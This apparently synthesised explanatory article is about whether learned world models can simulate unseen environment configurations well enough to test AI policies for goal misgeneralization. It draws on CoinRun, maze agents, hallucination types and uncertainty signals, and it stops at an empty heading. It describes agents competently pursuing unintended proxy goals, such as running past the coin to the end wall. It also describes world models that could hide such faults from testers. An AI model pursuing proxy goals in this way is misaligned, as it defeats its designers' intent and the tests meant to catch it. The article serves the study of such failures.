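# Whether learned world models can render environment configurations absent from their training data

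## Why a policy would be tested inside a learned simulation

A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment, such as a video game or a table with a robot arm over it, will change when an agent acts in it. The network bases each prediction on the agent's observations so far and its next action. Feeding the prediction back in with another action lets the network predict one step further, and repeating this loop produces a simulation. The network learns the simulation's rules from recordings instead of having them programmed in.

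An agent chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, which is usually another neural network. Engineers often train policies by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. A policy can act in the real environment or inside the world model, where it receives predictions instead of observations. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, reserves "trajectory" for steps in the real environment and "rollout" for steps that a model simulates. An imagined rollout is the sequence of simulated steps produced when a policy runs inside a world model.

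A configuration is an environment's particular layout, object positions, appearance and rules. Moving a cup to the other end of the table changes the configuration, and so does doubling the cup's weight. It is an open question whether a world model can represent configurations absent from its training recordings and correctly predict how they change over time. This matters for safety because some faults in a policy appear only when the configuration changes.

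### Two families of world model

Latent world models, of which the Dreamer line is the best known, predict a compressed internal code instead of images. Alongside the code for the next state, a Dreamer model predicts that state's reward and whether the episode continues, so a policy can train on imagined rollouts without rendering frames. The version in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which collected diamonds after learning only from a fixed set of recordings. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which the policy practised only in imagined rollouts.

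Generative video world models, chiefly Google DeepMind's Genie line, produce frames that a person can watch and steer. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the newest model on October 27, 2026. A user describes a scene in words or supplies an image, then moves through the result and can change the weather or add a character while it runs. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page lists training and testing agents among the intended uses. It also says that sessions last only a few minutes and that visual details and objects can drift, especially after several complex edits. Hafner and colleagues wrote that models like Genie 3, the previous version, still struggled with the precise physics of object interactions. Roughly, a Dreamer model fits one environment closely, while a Genie model can be asked for almost any scene, with less certainty that the mechanics are right.

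### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy stays competent in a new configuration but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In ordinary failure, by contrast, the policy gets stuck or acts erratically. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The most famous uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for touching a coin.

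During training, the coin always sat at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agent practised for 200 million time steps on 100,000 program-generated levels, so the platforms and enemies varied a great deal. Then the researchers put the coin in random reachable places. The agent ran and jumped as capably as before, but it generally went straight past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct throughout, but during training, getting the coin and going right had always earned the same amount.

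The policy might have learned to head for the end wall rather than simply to go right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic, a companion network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions at the wall, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference to its output. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different goals in the same training run, and neither goal was to reach the coin.

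The same researchers trained a mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. It kept relying on location even when the cheese appeared within a small region around the corner during training, and stopped only when that region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. The agent took the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials. Training was consistent with both "yellow things" and "lines" as the goal, so whether this counts as an error depends on which one the designer meant.

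*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with ten random seeds (different starting points for training) and found the same fault. The agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only by bumping into them. In the original experiment, however, the agent missed the coin less often than a policy blind to it would have. Both groups found that a small change to the training levels helped, though this requires knowing what to vary. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the fault by randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last 20% of the level, after which the agent went for coins placed anywhere.

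A third set of numbers shows how easy the fault is to miss even in the right test. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. That might pass for a half-learned goal. But a crude baseline that moved right, jumped right or moved down and right, at random, got the coin in 55.50%. The researchers think the remaining 3.63 points plausibly come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level it jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in plain view behind it. (The paper promotes a proprietary remedy from the company Aligned AI, but the comparison of the standard agent with the baseline does not depend on that remedy.)

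Shah and colleagues use "goal" to describe behaviour, and their definition requires no inner representation of a goal or desire for one. They concede that researchers built most of the known examples on purpose, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the fault is. In one clear exception, an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order trained beside an expert bot. When paired with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe its own penalties.

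### Why more test levels do not help

The usual check on a trained policy is to run it on fresh levels that it has never seen. CoinRun's designers made the game for exactly this check, and the faulty agent passes it. A little notation shows why. Let *E* be the set of levels with the coin at the right end, *R* the intended reward for getting the coin, and *R′* a reward for reaching the right end. On every level in *E*, the two pay out at the same moment. So for any policy π, the average total reward is identical under both:

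J_E(π, R) = J_E(π, R′)

A policy's score on *E* therefore doesn't show which of the two goals it pursues, no matter how many levels are tested. The goals can be distinguished only on a level outside *E*, where the coin is not at the right end.

Knowing how a policy was trained may be enough to predict its goal to some extent, without testing it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek particular objects and then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 new environments. Although the agents had never had to choose between two rewarding objects, a single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Goals from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different target. Brown and Young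 also built a method that predicts these preferences from the training history with strong accuracy.

An earlier result counts against relying on such predictions alone. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes and found that changing only the random seed could change which object an agent went for without making it less competent. Of 512 agents trained with one recipe, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A rule that correctly predicts what the recipe usually produces would still be wrong about that agent. Detecting the difference would require testing the individual policy in a configuration that reveals it.

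### When there is no simulator to edit

Moving the coin was easy because CoinRun is a program, and a learned model adds little when such a program is available. The search for levels that expose a policy's failures can also be automated. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training methods that seek out grid-world levels where a policy falls far short of the best achievable score. A learned model becomes worth considering when the environment is a physical place, such as a kitchen, and there is no code to change.

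The policy could instead be tested by rearranging the real kitchen. Real trials give the most trustworthy answer, as *GigaWorld-1* (2026) acknowledges, but they are slow, expensive and hard to scale to many kinds of change. Some are also dangerous. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of checking that a robot will not put plastic on a stove or leave broken glass on the floor. Testing this physically requires someone to set up the hazard. A hand-built physics simulator avoids the danger, but engineers must model every object, and soft objects and people are hard to simulate. Making the images realistic enough can also take months.

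The Gemini Robotics Team instead adapted Veo, a video generator, to predict what a robot's cameras would show as the robot moved. The team could then change the configuration by editing a photograph. In one test, they added a pink brush to a scene and told the policy to put the brush in a bowl. In the simulated rollout, the arm approached a banana, an object more familiar from training. This looks much like the CoinRun agent running past the coin, though the policy may just have failed to recognize the brush. *StressDream* (2026) looks for failures more aggressively, steering a video world model towards pessimistic outcomes for a given sequence of actions to expose risky behaviour.

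The configurations worth testing are the ones that the policy's training left out, but the world model may have learned from the same recordings. If a world model were trained on 100,000 CoinRun levels that all had the coin at the right end, there would be no obvious reason to expect it to render coins in the middle well. Training the world model on much broader data than the policy, as with Veo, may help. How much it helps has to be tested, and depends on what "absent from the training data" means in each case.

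### The argument in five premises

For a test inside a world model to catch goal misgeneralization, five things have to be true:

1. The fault shows only in shifted configurations, and the tester tries one where it does.
2. The world model can be put into that configuration.
3. The model evolves the configuration correctly under the policy's own actions.
4. The policy reacts to the imagined observations as it would to real ones.
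5. Whoever or whatever judges the rollout scores the outcome correctly.

Each of these can fail while the other four hold.

Choosing which configuration to test takes foresight, and Shah and colleagues regard the difficulty of anticipating every relevant kind of variation as a core problem. Sometimes the relevant change appears only later in an episode. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes in a grid world where it collected apples and picked up shields against monsters. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. A 25-step rollout from an ordinary starting position would have missed this, and the Veo rollouts, which lasted eight seconds each, could miss similar failures.

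Starting the simulation in the configuration to be tested is a separate obstacle. Dreamer 4's imagined rollouts start from moments in its dataset, so if no recording has a coin in the middle of a level, no rollout begins with one. A tester has to supply the scene from outside the dataset, and the model may represent it incorrectly. The error can go unnoticed, because if the model reverts to showing the coin at the right end, the faulty policy collects it and passes the test.

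Even if the starting scene is right, the model still has to respond correctly to whatever the policy does next, including mistakes that skilled demonstrators never made. *WorldFailBench* (2026) examines this for robots handling objects. It compares simulation with reality on the errors that policies make, the stage at which they make them and the scene changes that turn success into failure. It found substantial gaps across seven world models. Matching success rates can hide such gaps, because a robot that drops a cup in reality but never reaches it in the simulation has failed both times.

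A policy's reaction to generated images deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because policies can depend on details that people overlook. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that in the original maze experiment, shrinking the image for the agent made line-shaped objects vanish about half the time and gems only about 20% of the time. In their own simplified mazes, much of the apparent preference between colour and shape depended on which colour channel an agent happened to use. A generated frame could look perfect to a person and still shift such a policy towards the other object. Some evaluations don't test this reaction. One test in *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) gives the model a fixed sequence of actions for each trial and checks whether it predicts the right outcome. This is a fair test of the model's predictions, but the policy never sees a generated frame.

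Scoring is the last place an error can enter. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* uses a vision-language model to judge success from video, and rightly reports that judge's accuracy separately from the world model's. Latent models usually rely on a learned reward predictor instead, which could reward the wrong thing. In CoinRun, the critic learned from the same levels as the policy and learned to assign high value to the wall, with or without a coin. A reward predictor trained on those levels could make a similar mistake and give full marks to an agent that had just run past the coin.

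## What it means for a configuration to be absent from the training data

CoinRun builds its levels from more than four billion random seeds, so almost any level a tester tries will be literally absent from the training recordings. A world model may still predict such a level well. The odds of a good prediction are quite different if the tester moves the coin or doubles the gravity, so it helps to separate four kinds of absence.

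### Four kinds of absence

An unseen sample is a new level from the generator that made the training levels. This is the mildest kind of absence, but it still takes a lot of data to handle. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CoinRun and trained policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, then ran them on fresh ones. The policies overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and noticeably even with 16,000. (A world model has a different task from a policy, so the numbers may not carry over.)

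A recombination puts together elements that each occurred in training, but never with each other. If the training data included forest levels but monsters appeared only in desert levels, a forest level with monsters is a recombination. Extrapolation goes beyond the range of values that occurred in training, as with a level twice as long as the longest one recorded.

When a rule changes, the same action in the same situation has a different outcome. For example, touching a coin might subtract 10 points instead of adding them. A model that has learned the training data perfectly will then make a wrong prediction, unless something in its input indicates the change.

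*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the word "context" for whatever stays fixed during an episode but can differ between episodes, such as a level's seed or the friction of its floor. The context can affect the starting state, the appearance, the dynamics or the reward. Layouts, placements, appearance and rules can therefore each be new in several ways, as these invented variants of CoinRun illustrate:

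| | Unseen sample | Recombination | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Layout** | Another level from the generator | A long level with deep pits, when only short levels had them | A level twice as long as any in training |
| **Placement** | A monster on a different platform | A coin on a platform where only monsters stood | A monster higher up than any in training |
| **Appearance** | Another random choice of the usual scenery | A desert background with a character who appeared only in forests | A character who never appeared |
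| **Rules** | A gravity setting between two familiar ones | Low gravity on icy ground, when each occurred only without the other | Gravity twice as strong as the strongest in training |

The last row assumes that gravity varied during training. If it was constant, the training data contained no evidence of what happens when gravity differs, so doubling it amounts to changing a rule.

Fewer benchmarks test changes in physics than changes in arrangement. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state and 19 vary the dynamics. Rearranging or recolouring objects is generally easier than building a game engine with adjustable physics.

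### Familiar parts, unfamiliar combinations

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, give a formal account of recombination. They write the state of an environment as a list of factors, z = (z₁, …, z_K), such as the positions of the character and of a monster, and write a for the action. Three sets then describe the training data:

- The joint support, C_tr, contains every complete combination (z₁, …, z_K, a) that can occur in training.
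- The support of a single factor, Z_k, contains every value that factor k takes at any point in training. The actions have their own support, A.
- The Cartesian product, C_× = Z₁ × … × Z_K × A, contains every combination that one could assemble from those values.

The gap is the part of C_× outside C_tr. An unseen sample is inside C_tr, because the generator could have produced it during training. Recombinations fall in the gap, and extrapolations fall outside C_×. This scheme does not cover changed rules, because they alter the function that turns a state and an action into the next state, which Nam and colleagues hold fixed.

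In practice the boundaries are blurred. Exact positions almost never repeat, so the researchers estimate how densely the training data fill each region. In one check, they count a value as familiar if its estimated density is above that of the sparsest 1% of training samples. A combination "in the gap" may therefore be very rare in training rather than strictly absent. A frame that combines familiar factors, such as a familiar object and a familiar background, may still look unlike any frame in the recordings. A model that works from images has to interpret that frame before it can predict anything.

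### Why training accuracy cannot settle the question

The training loss depends only on predictions for combinations that occurred in training. Two predictors can agree on all of those and disagree on combinations that did not occur, so accuracy on the training data cannot show which one is right.

Nam and colleagues construct an extreme example. Suppose that all the recordings come from an expert who always takes the action π_E(z) in state z, and let T* be the true transition function. Now define a predictor that ignores the action it receives:

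T_deg(z, a) = T*(z, π_E(z))

This predictor ignores the action it is given and predicts the result of the action the expert would have taken. It has zero error on the recordings because the expert chose every action in them. But if two actions lead from the same state to different next states, a single prediction cannot be right for both, so the predictor must fail somewhere in C_×.

The example has a realistic counterpart in Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. When the agent is far from the block, experts nearly always move towards it. A model trained on their recordings could learn that the agent approaches the block, instead of learning what each action does. (Nam and colleagues did find that trained models responded less to the action in regions where expert behaviour was one-sided.)

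A world model that ignores actions would be dangerous in a test for goal misgeneralization. If the recorded players always collected the coin and the policy under test runs past it, the model would still show the character collecting it. Training on recordings with varied actions rules out a model that ignores actions entirely, but the model could still partly ignore them wherever the players' behaviour was predictable.

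### When new combinations are safe

Some recombinations should be easy. A step to the left leads to the same place whether the floor is blue or red, so a model that has learned how steps work on blue floors doesn't need to relearn it for red ones.

Nam and colleagues turn this idea into a sufficient condition. They consider one regime of interaction at a time, such as free movement or contact, and suppose that each part of the next state depends on only a few inputs. A complete combination can then be new even though every small rule receives inputs that were in its training data. If the model learned each small rule correctly on those inputs, it will also predict the new combination correctly. More precisely, if ε_k is the model's largest error on rule k within the training data, the total error on the new combination is at most

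√(ε₁² + … + ε_K²)

A simple example is a 4 × 4 grid world with an agent, a coin and a floor that is either blue or red. The agent can step up, down, left or right, and it stays where it is if it steps into the edge. It earns a reward whenever its step ends on the coin, which doesn't move. There are 16 possible cells for the agent, 16 for the coin, 2 floor colours and 4 actions, for a total of 2,048 combinations.

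Suppose the coin was always in the left half on blue floors and the right half on red floors during training, while everything else varied freely. The training data then contain 16 × 8 × 2 × 4 = 1,024 combinations, and the other 1,024 are absent from them.

Training covered every case of the small rules. The agent's next cell depends on its current cell and its action, which gives 64 cases. The reward depends on the agent's cell, the coin's cell and the action, which gives 1,024 cases. Each of these occurred on one floor colour or the other. The coin and the floor never change. A model that has learned these rules will correctly predict the outcome of all 2,048 combinations, even though only half of them occurred in training.

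In another version of the example, the floor stays plain and the object varies. The grid holds either a coin, which gives a reward, or a stone, which gives nothing. In training, coins were always in the right half and stones always in the left. As before, there are 2,048 combinations, and 1,024 of them are in training. But the reward now also depends on the kind of object, so its rule has 2,048 possible inputs, half of which are missing from training. Both "reward for landing on a coin" and "reward for landing on anything in the right half" fit every training example.

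These two rules disagree in only 64 of the 1,024 combinations in the gap. The agent steps onto a coin in the left half in 32 of them and onto a stone in the right half in the other 32. In the remaining 960, the agent doesn't step onto the object, so both rules correctly predict no reward. A model with the wrong rule would therefore be about 94% accurate on rewards even inside the gap, but it would be wrong in all 64 cases that matter for the test.

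Even when the training data covers the right inputs, a model can fail on new combinations of them. In the version with coloured floors, a model could learn that coins give reward only in the pairings of colour and side that occurred in training, and its training loss would be just as low. To generalize, the model has to ignore the colour, either by design or because training happens to favour simpler rules. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) therefore derives conditions for successful recombination that apply to the model's architecture as well as the training support.

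A suitable design could even handle the version with coins and stones. If a model represents each step only by whether it ends on the object and whether the object is a coin, all four combinations occurred in training, so none is absent from the data. The difficulty of a recombination therefore depends partly on how the model represents the scene.

Nam and colleagues offer their condition as an illustration and do not claim that a model can discover the small rules from expert recordings alone. They expect more difficulty when objects touch, because the effect of an action then depends on how everything is arranged.

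### What a moved coin demands of a model

CoinRun is closer to the grid with coins and stones than to the one with coloured floors. The following is reasoning, not an experimental result, about what a model could learn from recordings of the training game, in which the coin was always at the right end.

Moving the coin is a recombination if the factors are what an object is and where it stands, because coins and objects on mid-level platforms are both familiar and only the pairing is new. If the factor is instead the coin's distance from the end wall, it never varied in training, so any new value is extrapolation. Nam and colleagues leave out factors that never vary in training, so under that description the coin's position would not count as a factor. Recombination is the more hopeful description, but a trained network need not represent the level that way. According to the survey, generalization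 also becomes harder when training links two factors so tightly that an agent cannot learn that they vary independently, and in CoinRun's training levels the coin is always at the end wall.

Even if a tester gives the model a correct picture of a level with a coin in the middle, and the model keeps the coin in place as the character runs, it may still have to predict two events that never occurred in its training data.

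One absent configuration is the character touching a coin in mid-level. In the real game, this earns the reward and ends the level. But in the recordings, the character touched coins only next to the end wall, and episodes ended in mid-level only when the character died or ran out of time. The model might correctly end the level with a reward, or it might show the character running through the coin as if it were scenery, or dying as if the coin were a monster.

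The other event is the character reaching the end wall when no coin is there. In the training recordings, whenever the character reached the wall, it also got a coin and a reward, and the episode ended. In the real game with a moved coin, reaching the wall changes nothing, and the episode eventually times out with no reward, as the videos on a page called *coinrun videos* show. To reproduce this, the model has to continue past the point where every successful training episode stopped.

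For catching this fault, predicting the empty wall correctly matters more than predicting the touch. If the model predicted a reward at the empty wall, the faulty policy would be rewarded and the test would miss the fault. If the model is right about the wall but lets characters run through coins in mid-level, the faulty policy still scores zero. A policy that correctly heads for the coin also scores zero, so the test raises false alarms.

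The character's contact with the coin still matters for measuring how often the policy fails, because a policy that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it anyway. A person watching the rollout could notice the fault without any predicted reward if the video keeps the coin visible as the character passes it.

Broader training data might include the missing events, but under the wrong rules. Coins in mid-level are common in platform games, and touching one rarely ends the level. Cobbe and colleagues also made a variant called CoinRun-Platforms, in which several coins are scattered across the level. Each coin is worth 1 point, and play continues until the agent has collected them all, died or run out of time. A model trained on both games could reasonably predict that a coin in mid-level disappears and the run continues.

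### What robust agents must have learned

A theoretical result from Richens and Everitt (2024) seems more reassuring. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proved that an agent able to cope with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. A causal model predicts the effect of intervening to change a variable, whereas a purely statistical model records only which things occur together. In CoinRun, only an intervention such as moving the coin can show whether the coin or the end wall produces the reward.

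The theorem concerns local interventions, which change a variable without reference to any other variable, for example by moving an object. It assumes that the agent's regret, the gap between its expected payoff and the best achievable one, stays below some bound δ for every local intervention and every random mixture of them. An observer can then reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's choices alone. For small δ, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and it is zero when the agent is optimal.

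In the proof, the agent is told that one change will happen with probability q and another otherwise. As q varies, the agent switches to a different decision at a value that depends on the probabilities in the environment, and enough of these switching points determine the whole model. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies under such changes.

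None of this shows that a given trained model will be right about a moved coin. The theorem assumes an agent that is already robust, and the CoinRun policy is not. Testers who already knew that a policy coped with every such change would have little need for the test. The theorem is also about what a policy must encode, so it guarantees nothing about a separately trained simulator.

Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. If the coin was always at the wall, the recordings alone do not show whether the coin or the wall ends the level, so no training method can guarantee robustness to a moved coin without a further assumption, such as a built-in preference for rules about objects over rules about places.

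An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, praises the result but calls the term "world model" misleading, because the proof reconstructs a model from the agent's behaviour without showing that the agent uses such a model internally. The post also calls it unnatural that the agent learns of each change directly, when real agents have to notice changes through their senses. Richens and Everitt answer this second objection well. Coping with an announced change is strictly easier than coping with an unannounced one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does.

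The original theorem also excludes tasks such as CoinRun, in which the agent's actions influence its payoff by changing the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to these tasks, but still assumes that the agent adapts to distribution shifts.

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) assumes competence at many goals in a single, unchanging environment instead of robustness to changes. It proves that if an agent reliably achieves long sequences of goals there, its policy encodes the probabilities that one state follows another. The longer the sequences, the more accurate this encoded model must be. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes needs no such model, and even a capable agent may not have learned improbable transitions. The proof also assumes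 that the agent can get from any state to any other. In ordinary CoinRun, no series of moves leads to a level with the coin in the middle, so the result does not show that a highly competent agent has learned what would happen in such a level.

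## How latent models misread a scene they have not seen

To start an imagined rollout from a picture, a latent world model must first turn the picture into its internal code. If a tester supplies a picture of a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle and the model encodes it wrongly, the rollout starts from a scene the tester did not choose.

### From a picture to a prediction

DreamerV3, as described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, has six learned parts. At each time step *t*, the model receives an image x_t. It keeps a running memory h_t and a code z_t for the current moment, and a_t is the agent's action. Hats mark predictions, and "~" means the model samples from a probability distribution.

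- Sequence model: h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
- Encoder: z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)
- Transition predictor: ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)
- Reward predictor: r̂_t ~ p(r̂_t | h_t, z_t)
- Continuation predictor: ĉ_t ~ p(ĉ_t | h_t, z_t)
- Decoder: x̂_t ~ p(x̂_t | h_t, z_t)

The sequence model first updates the memory. The encoder then computes the code from the memory and the image, while the transition predictor has to guess the same code from the memory alone. The last three parts use the memory and the code to estimate the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself. All six parts train together on one loss:

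L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

The first term penalizes errors in the predicted images, rewards and continuation flags. The second moves the transition predictor's output towards the encoder's code. The third gently moves the encoder's code towards that output, which makes the codes easier to predict.

An imagined rollout uses no images after its starting point. The model feeds its own prediction ẑ_t back in place of z_t, for 16 steps at a time when a policy is training. It therefore encodes a visible configuration from images at the start and afterwards carries it only in h_t and z_t. In one demonstration, DreamerV3 received five frames from a three-dimensional maze and a list of actions, and predicted the next 45 frames. Any corridor not shown in the five frames had to come from patterns in the training data.

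DreamerV3's own policy uses the memory and the code directly, but a policy that works from images would also depend on the decoder.

A single image does not show how strong gravity is. Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* that DreamerV3 can pick up such hidden properties only gradually, from how things move, and must store them in the same fixed-size memory that tracks the motion. They added a separate encoder that infers hidden properties from recent observations and actions and summarizes them in eight numbers. When they changed one of these numbers, an imagined ball on a string swung faster and in a smaller arc, as if gravity were stronger and the string shorter. The change was physically plausible, but it altered both properties at once, so a tester could not use that number to adjust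 gravity alone.

### What Dreamer 4 changed

Hafner and colleagues rebuilt most of this design for Dreamer 4. They now begin by training a video tokenizer on its own. Its encoder turns frames into codes, and its decoder learns to reconstruct the frames even when a random share of their patches, up to 90%, has been removed. The researchers then freeze the tokenizer and train a transformer to predict the next frame's codes from earlier codes and actions. This second stage cannot correct how the tokenizer encodes a scene.

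Dreamer 4's transformer attends to the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds. It has no running memory h_t, so a configuration is stored only in the codes for those frames. If a coin stays out of view for longer than that, it may be gone or somewhere else when the character returns. Hafner and colleagues list short memory among the model's main weaknesses.

To generate a frame, the transformer starts from random noise and removes it in steps. The method, flow matching, trains the network on mixtures of noise z₀ and a real code z₁:

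z_τ = (1 − τ) z₀ + τ z₁

Here τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean code. In the standard version, the network f learns the direction from the noise to the code, z₁ − z₀. Hafner and colleagues found that this can cause subtle errors that build up over long videos, so Dreamer 4 predicts the clean code itself. At the finest step size, the main part of its loss is

‖f(z_τ, τ, d, a) − z₁‖²

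where d is the step size and a the actions. For larger steps, the network learns to match the result of two smaller ones, which lets it produce a frame in four steps.

Two other choices matter for testing policies. The reward predictor uses task inputs that the rest of the transformer cannot access, so the task can influence the predicted frames only through the agent's actions. The researchers trained the model to predict frames on a uniform sample of the recordings, without favouring successful ones, to avoid optimistic predictions.

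### Three kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what the environment would do. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) investigates where hallucinations arise, using 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, including robot arms, walking figures, mazes and arcade games. The recordings mix expert play, human play, random actions and episodes in which the agent does nothing. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter Dreamer 4-type model on 200 of the tasks and held out 10 that they had designed for the study. They had a simulator for every task, so they could check the model's predictions against what would happen.

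Nam and colleagues describe three kinds of hallucination. Perceptual hallucination happens in the tokenizer, before the model predicts anything. Given a maze layout absent from training, the tokenizer may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a training maze. The transformer then predicts movement through the wrong maze. New combinations of familiar factors can also cause perceptual hallucination, so they separately analysed models that received the true state and needed no encoder.

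In the second kind, the model largely ignores the action, as a model trained only on experts' Push-T recordings might. Hansen and Wang detect this by shuffling actions among recordings and measuring how much the prediction error grows. They count the actions as ignored if the error grows by less than 10%. A planner using such a model may choose the wrong action, according to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026).

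In the third kind, scene divergence, the rollout drifts over several steps into something physically impossible. In Pong, for example, the ball may teleport back into play after a point. Hansen and Wang count a rollout as divergent if it matches the real video no better than repeating the last frame would.

In the CoinRun test, perceptual hallucination could make the model place the coin back at the end wall before the rollout began, and scene divergence could make the coin disappear during the rollout.

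### Three warning signals

Hansen and Wang derived three signals from the model itself, with no extra training or labels. The first decodes a predicted code ẑ into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the code has moved:

u_r = ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

The second, u_f, measures how much the network's estimate of the clean code keeps changing during denoising. If x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ is the estimate at step k, then u_f is roughly the average of ‖x̂⁽ᵏ⁾ − x̂⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾‖ over the second half of the steps. The third, u_s, is the variance of the predicted code when the model repeats the prediction from different random noise. Fast-moving scenes raise all three, so Hansen and Wang divide each signal by m, the typical change in the code from one frame to the next.

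On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with rollout quality. The table gives AUROCs for how well the signals and some simpler measures detect failures. An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Measure | Actions ignored | Scene divergence |
|---|---|---|
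| Round-trip error (u_r / m) | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Instability while removing noise (u_f / m) | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variance across noise seeds (u_s / m) | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone (m) | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

These are good scores, but the amount of motion alone predicts scene divergence about as well as the three signals do. The signals add more when the model ignores actions. All the sequences came from the 200 training tasks, and there is no comparable score for perceptual hallucination. The average normalized round-trip error was 3.86 on the ten held-out tasks, compared with 1.33 on ten familiar ones. This error can therefore indicate that a whole task is new, but it may not identify a particular scene that the model has misread.

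Round-trip error, the change in a code after it is decoded and re-encoded, may not reveal that the tokenizer has misread a scene. If the tokenizer has replaced an unfamiliar maze with a familiar one, its code describes the familiar maze. Decoding and re-encoding that code should barely change it, so the error would be low despite the mistake. A more direct check is to decode the starting code and compare the result with the picture the tester supplied. The comparison should focus on the objects that matter, since a missing coin changes only a few pixels.

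### When the warnings fail

Older Dreamer-type models give more reason for caution. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained five extra predictors to guess a model's next code and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Rollouts that started in unfamiliar states, where the predictors disagreed most, tended to drift back towards familiar ones. The disagreement then shrank, even though the rollouts still differed from the real environment. The model could overestimate future reward when the familiar states were rewarding. Berger and colleagues call their evidence for the drift qualitative, and their unfamiliar states were not new layouts.

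In CoinRun, a similar drift could turn the altered level back into an ordinary one, and the warning would fade as it did so.

In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models in a first-person maze and then opened a door to a room that had been sealed during training. With DreamerV3, the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how spread out it is, distinguished the new room from familiar places with an AUROC of 0.31. Reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.06. Both scores are well below 0.5, which means that entropy and error tended to be lower in the new room than in the rest of the maze, as if the new room were more familiar. Its walls were the same as those elsewhere, so each frame was easy to reconstruct even though the layout was new. Comparing a starting picture with its reconstruction would not have revealed the change.

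Wen and colleagues' remedy is to make the model estimate how much experience supports each prediction. The model outputs an amount of evidence S, and its doubt is

u = W / (W + S)

where W is a constant. Training pushes the evidence down wherever recorded experience does not hold it up, so the model can make a sharp prediction and still report high doubt. This signal scored 0.77 on DreamerV3 and between 0.82 and 0.96 on three other world models. Some standard measures also did well on particular models, but none did so on all four.

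The model received real images from the new room, which made the test easier than a fully imagined one. Wen and colleagues also tested rollouts without new images, and the model's uncertainty rose when random actions replaced the recorded ones, but those rollouts did not start in a deliberately altered layout. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses a signal that depends even more directly on real images, the distance between the predicted code and the code of the actual next frame. This signal could help a robot at work, but a tester who has only an imagined configuration has no such frame.

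### Locating the error with MEND

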